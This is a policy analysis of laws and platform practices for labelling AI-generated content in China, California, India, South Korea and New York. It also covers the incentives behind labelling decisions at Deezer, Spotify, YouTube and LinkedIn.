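Large Chinese platforms and AI companies introduced labels and detection tools when the rules took effect, Caixin Global (2025) reported. The first major enforcement action came in February 2026, according to Li (2026). The regulator penalised 13,421 accounts and had more than 543,000 items removed (TechNode, 2026), and it told platforms to step up their checks.

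People in China made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The removals equal about 0.03% of that number. This percentage doesn't measure compliance, because the removals include impersonation and invented incidents, which would not have been allowed even with a label. A compliance rate would need a count of unlabelled AI posts still online, which the regulator's totals don't include.

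That April the regulator punished three platforms for labelling failures. China Daily names them as the video editor CapCut, the AI character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. The operators received warnings and orders to correct the failures, and the responsible staff faced penalties. All three apps make AI content, and none is mainly a place to watch what strangers post. On the big video sites, the reported penalties fell on account holders.

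In May China's regulator made it compulsory to label short videos before publishing them. Uploaders must choose from a list, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026) lists six categories, including AI-generated and fictional content. Twelve companies, including the marketplace Taobao, tried the scheme first. Platforms must also review old videos in batches and add missing labels, according to China Daily's *每日一词* (2026), whereas the EU exempts deepfakes made before its rules began.

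The original measures already required platforms to prompt uploaders for a declaration. The regulator added a compulsory step eight months later, which suggests that many uploaders had ignored the prompt.

Later totals are larger but less relevant. Yicai Global (2026) reports that authorities took down more than 520,000 short videos between January and May, but the campaign targeted fake and staged videos generally. The 5.61 million items in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) include violent and vulgar material. China's labelling rules are part of a system that removes whatever the authorities call false, and the published figures don't separate labelling enforcement from those removals.

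### California makes platforms show what the file records

California's AI Transparency Act at first covered only companies that make AI generators. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended it to social networks, file-sharing sites, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. Spotify and Etsy don't obviously fit any of these categories.

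The legislature rewrote the platform duty before it took effect. The version signed on 30 September, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), requires platforms to detect provenance data and show whether it identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a camera. Platforms must also name any generator or camera and let users inspect the data. As far as technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip the data from uploads or downloads.

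The duty covers only data that follows, or works with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA credentials probably qualify, but SynthID, Google's private watermark, probably doesn't. Kling's "AIGC" field is a less clear case. It looks like the hidden label that Chinese law requires, so many generators must use something like it, but a Californian court might not consider it widely adopted.

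If a file carries no such data, the platform has no duty, so it doesn't have to run a detector or ask the uploader anything.

The information must be "clearly and conspicuously available to users". A notice in a menu is available but probably not conspicuous, though a company could argue that an icon leading to the menu is enough. This matters on Instagram, where 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found appeared only in the description.

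A violator owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. The wording doesn't make clear whether a platform's whole failure is one violation a day or each unlabelled post is its own violation. If a court chose the first reading, a full year would cost $1.8 million, about four minutes of Meta's revenue. Under the second, a thousand unlabelled posts would cost $5 million a day.

A second amendment signed the same day, SB 1000, ended the requirement that AI companies offer users a visible mark. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), it kept the requirement for a hidden mark and extended it to generators with fewer than a million users. More files should therefore reach platforms with a hidden mark, and viewers will depend more on platforms to reveal it.

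### India makes not looking the risk

India's rules took effect ten days after the government issued them. Their strictest duties apply to social networks with more than 5 million registered users in India. These companies must ask uploaders to declare synthetic content, verify those declarations and make sure the content is labelled, according to Nishith Desai Associates (2026). The duty covers only realistic images, audio and video.

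In the US and the EU, a platform's lawyers may worry that looking for AI content will weaken its protection from liability for users' posts. In India, that protection depends on due diligence, which now includes checking users' declarations about AI content, so a large platform that doesn't check risks losing the protection.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. A platform loses its protection when someone takes it to court over a particular post, so India has no totals like those China publishes for its campaigns. The same rules give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content once it is flagged, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. With so little time, a company will probably delete a doubtful deepfake rather than consider labelling it.

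### How the drafts shrank

In July 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) described a much broader version of AB 853. That version covered advertising networks, web browsers and all large messaging services, required a conspicuous "label", and banned tools designed mainly to remove hidden marks.

The final law has none of these, and it replaces "label" with "user interface", which gives designers more room. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) confirms that the September amendments removed several platform duties, but it does not identify whose objections led to this.

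The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, complained that the bill would legislate "before the tools for compliance are widely available". That was a fair point about cameras, and the law gives their makers until 2028, but it was a weaker one about large social networks, several of which were already reading C2PA credentials. The association had also published its own provenance standard. Two other technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill too. Supporters included Consumer Reports and Truepic, which sells image authentication tools and so also had a commercial interest.

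The Recording Industry Association of America joined the opponents between July and September, possibly over piracy concerns, although its members have welcomed AI labels on streaming services. AB 853 allowed platforms to meet the inspection duty by letting users download the content with its data attached. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that copyright owners privately objected to this, but doesn't name them. AB 2713 replaced that option with a download of the data alone and passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0.

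The same committee notes that courts have blocked a California law requiring platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. AB 853 may fare better in court because it requires platforms to pass on the information recorded in a file, not to judge whether a post is deceptive.

India's government narrowed its October 2025 draft rules after hearing from stakeholders, excluding routine and good-faith uses of AI, according to Mondaq. The draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of an image, but the final rules require only that labels be prominent.

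### South Korea and New York

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer generative AI services to tell users that the service uses AI and to label its output. A person who uses such a service to make a video has no duty under the Act, and neither does the site where they post it. In December 2025 the government announced a plan to require advertisers to label AI-generated ads and to make platforms responsible for checking that they do.

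New York's law covers "synthetic performers", AI-generated figures that are meant to pass for human performers but don't depict an identifiable real person. Whoever produces the advertisement must disclose the synthetic performer if they know about it. The medium that carries the ad isn't liable, but Google can put its label on the ad itself for campaigns aimed at New York.

### What a duty to read signals would have caught

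The platforms missed 23 of the 59 uploads in the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Sorted by the signal in the file, those misses show how far each law could reach:

| Missed uploads | Signal in the file | California's duty, had it applied | China's duty, had it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Valid C2PA credentials | Covered | Covered |
| 6 | Kling's "AIGC" metadata | Arguable | Covered |
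| 2 | Other machine-readable signals | Depends on the format | Covered |
| 5 | Luma's visible watermark only | Not covered | "Suspected", if the platform detects it |

Labelling the first ten would have raised the platforms' combined score from 61% to 78%, and labelling the first 18 would have raised it to 92%. Under a duty on creators, none of them might have been labelled, because the researchers did not change the declaration settings, as a careless or dishonest uploader would not.

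A duty to read signals also applies no matter who posts the file. In the EU, if a private person shares a fake flood video on Instagram, probably neither the person nor Instagram has to label it. California's rule would apply to any uploader, provided the signal survived. Breaches would also be easier to prove. Anyone can upload a file with valid credentials and check whether the notice appears, whereas a case against a creator requires evidence of who they are and how they made the video.

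The ban on stripping credentials from files solves a problem that creators can't solve themselves. When a rule binds every platform on the same day, none has a reason to wait for its rivals. The words "technically feasible" leave platforms some room for excuses, but TikTok already attaches new credentials to files it has labelled.

California's law would not require platforms to label a fake if its maker removed the signals before uploading it. Some of the 29 unlabelled deepfakes in the risky searches were probably like that. The law might help such fakes slightly if viewers start to trust whatever has no notice. China and India ask platforms to check more than the file's own data, which catches more fakes but brings back the wrong labels that detectors produce.

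A company that builds the software for California could switch it on everywhere at little extra cost. But Google's separate treatment of ads aimed at New York suggests that a company may not want to.

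## Which pressures have made platforms label more?

Several platforms have begun labelling more AI content, and law can't be the whole explanation. Deezer tagged AI-generated albums in June 2025, more than a year before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applied, and the Act doesn't oblige hosting platforms to label anything. California won't require social networks to show the provenance data recorded in a file until January 2027.

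At least eight pressures could have played a part. Each gives a company a reason to do something slightly different, and each has a case that doesn't fit:

| Pressure | What it gives a platform a reason to do | A case that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and spam | Find fake streams, withhold royalties, delete tracks | Spotify has the same problem but doesn't show listeners what its detection tools find |
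| Rights holders' bargaining power | Favour human music in payments and recommendations | LinkedIn has no royalty pool and still acted |
| Users' demand | Show labels, offer filters | Instagram's head opposes filtering out AI content |
| Advertisers' worries | Keep ads away from low-effort videos | YouTube still lets labelled videos earn money from ads |
| Rivals that label | Match them | Reddit has no site-wide AI policy |
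| Cheaper detection | Label what uploaders don't declare | Apple has a detector but relies on record companies' declarations |
| Published audits | Label the kinds of file that auditors post | Instagram had not improved five months after the first audit |
| Law | Label what the law covers, where it applies | Deezer moved before the EU's rules applied |

Timing alone can't separate these causes, because most of the pressures were present at once in the summer of 2026, and a company that changed its rules in August had probably started work months earlier. A better test is whether a company did what a particular pressure gave it reason to do, and whether companies without that pressure did the same.

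### Deezer's tags

Between January and June 2025, the number of AI-generated tracks reaching Deezer doubled from about 10,000 to more than 20,000 a day. On 13 June Rob Stringer, the chairman of Sony Music Group, raised streaming fraud in a presentation to investors, according to Music Business Worldwide (2025). Deezer introduced its tags a week later. A week is too short to build such a feature, so the speech can't have caused the tags, though record companies may have been complaining in private for much longer.

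Deezer (2025) said it detects and tags AI tracks to fight fraud and to maintain the trust of users and the music industry. Fraud explains why it built a detector, but tags do nothing to stop fraud. Spotify and Apple Music also receive AI tracks in large numbers, yet neither labelled them that year.

Deezer competes with much larger services that offer mostly the same songs, so it has to give people another reason to choose it. Tagging also put little of its listening at risk, because AI tracks had only about 0.5% of its streams. If a tag cut listening to those tracks by 7%, total listening would fall by about 0.035%.

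Deezer now earns money from detection too. According to Deezer (2026), the Hungarian performers' rights body EJI and the Dutch collecting society BumaStemra have licensed its detector. Deezer also says Billboard uses it to find AI tracks in its charts. But Deezer began selling the detector seven months after it introduced the tags, so the sales may be more a result of the policy than a motive for it.

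### Spotify's two steps

Spotify announced its first large AI policy in September 2025, after Deezer's tags, the Velvet Sundown affair and, as Music Week notes, Deezer's latest figures on AI uploads. Spotify stressed spam, explaining that its yearly payouts had grown from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024 and that so much money attracts "bad actors". It built a spam filter and left AI disclosure to uploaders.

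The AI Persona badge, which Spotify announced on 11 August 2026, has more than one possible cause. What Hi-Fi?'s *Spotify is finally doing something to combat AI music* presents it as following Qobuz, Deezer and Tidal. Article 50 of the EU AI Act had also taken effect nine days earlier. The Act doesn't require Spotify to label artists, but the owner of an invented singer can use the badge to make a disclosure that the Act may require of them.

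Spotify said it introduced the badge because listeners complained about AI artists who seemed human. This explanation fits better than the others because the badge marks invented artists, however their music was made, and doesn't affect their royalties. Record companies worried about the royalty pool would have asked for nearly the opposite, a measure that targeted AI-made music and its royalties.

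Spotify also had a reputation to protect. According to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026), musicians feared that the company would fill its playlists with its own AI music. They had some reason to suspect this, since the musician Damon Krukowski had pointed out that companies connected to Spotify own some of the background music on its playlists. Excluding AI personas from recommendations only partly addresses that fear, because the badge would miss most background music.

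### YouTube treats music and video differently

When YouTube first required creators to disclose realistic AI content in 2024, it put most labels in the expanded description. According to YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, videos about health, news, elections and finance also had a more prominent label on the video itself. YouTube therefore had a visible label two years before it gave one to all photorealistic AI videos in May 2026.

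Three things happened in the months before that change. In January YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views under its policy on "inauthentic content", according to Compare the Cloud. In March Indicator found that YouTube labelled only about half of the test files. More than 200 advocates signed an open letter asking YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, to stop the site recommending AI slop to children, Tubefilter (2026) reports.

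The letter is a weak explanation for the labels, because its signatories wanted different recommendations and YouTube says labels don't affect recommendations (Rasik, 2026, *YouTube updates AI labeling system with automatic detection tools*). The audit is a better explanation, because YouTube also began to detect AI videos that uploaders hadn't declared. YouTube's own explanation was that its users "value transparency when it comes to generative AI content" (quoted in TechRound, 2026).

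YouTube has since gone further with music. It began labelling AI songs in October 2026 and announced on 4 December that it excludes fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). Makers of labelled AI videos can still earn money.

YouTube therefore treats AI music and AI video differently, even though the same engineers and laws apply to both. The most likely reason is that a music subscription is worth little without the catalogues of a few large record companies, and those companies earn more when AI tracks don't get a share of the payouts. Video creators are too scattered to have the same bargaining power. This difference is the best evidence that rights holders influence platforms, although YouTube may have been following Tidal, which had already stopped paying for AI tracks.

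### LinkedIn demotes instead of labelling

On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn added its "AI slop" button and, according to Compare the Cloud, used classifiers to recommend such posts less often. LinkedIn has no royalty pool or record companies to satisfy, and it may even have had a reason to leave AI posts alone, since one study associated AI writing on the site with greater engagement.

Members' irritation is a more convincing cause than Article 50, which took effect three days later but doesn't require platforms to demote dull posts. Members used the button heavily, and LinkedIn depends on professionals continuing to read their feeds.

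LinkedIn didn't tell readers which posts AI had written. If users mainly complain that AI posts are bad, a company can satisfy them by hiding the posts, and it needs labels only for users who want to know how something was made.

### Advertisers, auditors and regulators

Advertisers have influenced platforms before. In June 2020, during a boycott over hate speech, Unilever stopped advertising on Facebook in the US. The same day, Facebook said it would label posts that broke its rules but that it left up because it considered them newsworthy.

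No similar boycott over unlabelled AI content seems to have happened. YouTube's January purge removed videos that many advertisers would avoid, but it did so by closing channels, not by labelling videos. An advertiser that dislikes AI slop wants its ad to run somewhere else, and a label doesn't move the ad. Many advertisers also have reason to resist labels on their own work, because they use AI themselves and clicks fell by nearly a third in one field test when ads disclosed it.

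The evidence for audits is mixed. After Indicator's first test, every platform it retested had improved by March except Instagram, which caught up by September. X, which Indicator hadn't tested, did worst of the four platforms in September. Public embarrassment may explain some of this. But X differs from the others in many ways, and three more labelled files would have brought it level with TikTok.

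The clearest evidence that laws make platforms label more comes from Google, which shows AI labels on ads outside the menu only for the EU, India and New York. The company and its software are the same everywhere, so the law almost certainly explains the difference.

### What people say they want

Wendel reports that 80% of the 9,000 adults in an October 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer agreed that services should clearly label fully AI-generated music. Ipsos surveyed people aged 18 to 65 online in the US, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, with quotas to keep each sample nationally proportional. Among the 6,791 who used streaming services, 73% wanted to know if their service was recommending such music, and 45% wanted to filter it out.

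The order of the questions probably helped. Before being asked about labels, everyone listened to three songs, two of them AI-generated, and tried to identify the AI ones. Almost all (97%) failed, and 52% felt uncomfortable about being unable to tell. If passing meant getting all three right, someone guessing at random on each song would pass one time in eight, so a 3% pass rate suggests that people mostly took the AI songs for human ones.

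Some answers were also inconsistent. Among streaming users, 66% said they would listen to AI music at least once out of curiosity and 40% said they would skip it without listening, so at least 6% must have said both.

In its 2025 AI Monitor, Ipsos asked a broader question, whether companies that use AI should have to disclose it. Sherlock Communications reports that 79% of respondents in 30 countries agreed, and 40% agreed strongly. The question covers banks' chatbots as well as AI-generated songs, so the results are weak evidence of which posts people want labelled.

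Luminate's quarterly US survey asks how knowing about AI would change people's interest in music. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports that in September 2025, 44% were less interested in music made with generative AI and 24% were more interested, a net interest of −20. Net interest had been −13 in May 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

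That trend may already have reversed. In Luminate's July 2026 study, 38% of respondents were less interested and 28% were more interested, a net interest of −10, according to Interspace Music's *Luminate Study*. However, all 1,758 respondents had heard of generative AI, so the figures may not be strictly comparable.

Attitudes to AI-generated content vary widely by age. Respondents aged 13 to 17 were more likely to be attracted than put off by it in every medium, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*. Net interest in AI-generated social media content was 58 points lower among 18- to 24-year-olds. A social network would therefore face quite different demands from its school-age users and its young adults.

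### What people do

University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) describes three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked in general, 88% of people said they preferred human-made music. After less than a minute of listening, they rated an AI song as highly when it was labelled AI as when it was labelled "human-made". But even people who enjoyed the AI music were 15 to 25% less willing to endorse it, for example by sharing it or exploring the artist's other work.

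If that holds outside the studies, labels would hurt social networks more than subscription services, because the label made people reluctant to share things but hardly affected whether they kept listening.

A stronger test of demand is whether people leave a service that tells them little about what is AI-generated. In *Inside The Movement of Artists and Fans Boycotting Spotify*, Mixmag interviewed listeners who had left Spotify. One complained about AI artists in a playlist for the game Fallout, but had "a few different reasons" for switching. Others quoted in the article objected to low artist pay or to an investment in the defence company Helsing.

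These departures don't show up in Spotify's totals. *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%* (Cobb, 2026) reports growth in both subscribers and revenue in the third quarter of 2026. YipitData (2026), which analyses emailed receipts from a panel of US consumers, found that 5.4% of people who cancelled Spotify between February and April 2026 started paying for a rival they hadn't recently used, down from 6.4% a year earlier. If missing AI labels were driving people to rivals, that share should have risen. However, the panel can't show whether more people cancelled in total, and Deezer is a minor service in the US.

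Deezer's direct subscriptions grew by 8.4% in France and 9.2% elsewhere in the year to June 2026, reaching 5.8 million in total, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer’s direct subscribers grow to 5.8m in H1 2026* (2026). Even if all of the roughly 460,000 added subscribers had left Spotify because of AI music, which is very unlikely, Spotify would have lost about 0.15% of its paying customers.

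Deezer credits the growth to its "strategic focus" in France and to its branding elsewhere. AI tags are part of that brand, but the company doesn't say how much they contributed. Its total subscriptions, including those sold through partners, fell to 8.9 million as an old partnership wound down. Deezer's published survey results don't show whether anyone would pay more or switch services to get labels.

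### How likely must a fine be?

If users rarely leave, a fine might give a platform a stronger reason to label. Suppose a social network has revenue of €50 billion a year, 10% of it from AI-generated posts. If labels cut engagement with those posts by 7%, and revenue falls in proportion, labelling them all would cost €350 million a year (€50 billion × 0.10 × 0.07).

The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of turnover, here €3 billion. A company that cared only about money would label if doing so removed a yearly risk of that fine greater than €350 million ÷ €3 billion, or about 12%. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

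| Assumption | Yearly cost of labelling | Fine | Chance of a fine at which labelling pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | €350m | €3bn | 12% |
| The company labels only in the EU, which brings in a quarter of its revenue | €87.5m | €3bn | 2.9% |
| Users spend four-fifths of the lost engagement on other posts | €70m | €3bn | 2.3% |
| The fine is 1% of turnover | €350m | €500m | 70% |
| The fine is the same size as X's in December 2025 | €350m | €120m | Never |

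This cost estimate is probably too high. The 7% is based on likes on TikTok, not revenue, and much of the lost engagement would probably move to other posts. A platform that already labels some AI content would pay only for labelling the rest. A company can also limit labels to Europe, as Google partly does with ads, but the Commission calculates the maximum fine on worldwide turnover.

The fine assumed in the example is probably too high as well. The Commission rarely imposes the maximum, and it judges a platform's measures as a whole, so a platform that labelled everything could still be fined for other failings. The case against X took two years, and in that time the example platform would have saved €700 million by not labelling.

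The chance of a fine is the hardest number to estimate, because the Commission has not yet fined anyone over missing AI labels. A manager could reasonably put it below 2%, and at that level labelling is not the better choice in any row of the table. The Commission can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its orders, but only after it has built a case. These can reach 5% of average daily turnover, here about €6.8 million a day.

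Penalties under California's law could be larger if a court counted each unlabelled post as a separate violation. At $5,000 per post per day, leaving a few hundred posts unlabelled for a year would cost the example platform more than labelling everything.

### Making honesty cheaper

Changing what happens to people who declare AI use may work better than threatening the platform. One proposal is to credit human effort in the label. In the TikTok research by Carney and colleagues, viewers reacted less badly to an AI tool that sounded as if it took effort to use, and Sherlock Communications advises brands to show the research, art direction and editing behind a post. Uploaders can easily exaggerate their effort, but Content Credentials already record edits, so a platform could show a signed edit history next to the label instead of relying on the uploader's claims.

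Badges for verified people don't rely on uploaders admitting that they used AI. Spotify has verified hundreds of thousands of artists, most of them independent, and musicians benefit from applying. But the badge confirms only an artist's identity, and it could cast suspicion on new human musicians who don't have one yet.

Filters help listeners but put honest uploaders at a disadvantage. If the 45% of streaming users who told Ipsos they wanted to filter out AI music all did so, someone who declared an AI track could lose nearly half of their potential audience. By comparison, a label on TikTok reduces likes by 7 to 8%. Deezer can offer a filter more safely because its filter doesn't depend on declarations. A setting that reduces AI content without removing it, such as TikTok's, does less harm to the uploader's reach.

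Common rules would stop uploaders and platforms from gaining by moving to whoever requires the least disclosure. Spotify supports a shared format for AI credits through DDEX, a body that sets data standards for the music industry, so that listeners see the same information on every service. The format alone doesn't oblige anyone to fill it in, but Apple Music is making declarations compulsory, and distributors usually deliver the same song to many services. Once a distributor has collected the declaration for Apple, it could send it to Spotify with almost no extra work.

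The rules also need to cover the same content, or creators will switch to content the rules don't cover. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* (2026) points out that YouTube's prominent label applies to photorealistic AI videos but not to animated ones, which gives musicians an incentive to choose animation.

The last proposal is to promise that declaring AI use won't affect ranking, as YouTube and TikTok do. This conflicts with excluding AI content from recommendations. In 2025 Spotify said that AI disclosure was not about "down-ranking tracks". A year later, it excluded AI personas from recommendations, which Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Labels AI-Generated Artists, Hides Recommendations*, calls an "algorithmic penalty". Spotify can technically keep both policies, because the promise covers credits on songs and the exclusion covers invented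 artists. But someone with an invented singer and an AI-generated song may not trust that distinction.

Suppose an AI persona gets 100,000 streams a month, 60% of them from recommendations, at €0.0035 each. If its owner declares it, it loses the recommended streams, and the remaining 40,000 a month earn €840 over six months. If the owner stays silent and Spotify's reviewers take six months to notice, it earns €2,100. The reviewers then apply the same badge and exclusion that declaring would have brought, so the owner always earns more by staying silent. Spotify also lets artists declare after it has caught them.

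Instagram's rule instead rewards declaring AI use. But if Spotify copied it, the listeners who complained about AI personas would again find them in their playlists.

Spotify could keep the exclusion and still give owners a reason to declare their personas by taking back the royalties of those they didn't declare. An owner who stayed silent would then end up with nothing if caught and €2,100 if not, while one who declared would be sure of €840. Declaring would earn more on average once the chance of being caught passed 60%. Spotify starts its reviews with the most popular profiles, so it might reach that level for a band like the Velvet Sundown, but probably not for the thousands of profiles with small audiences.
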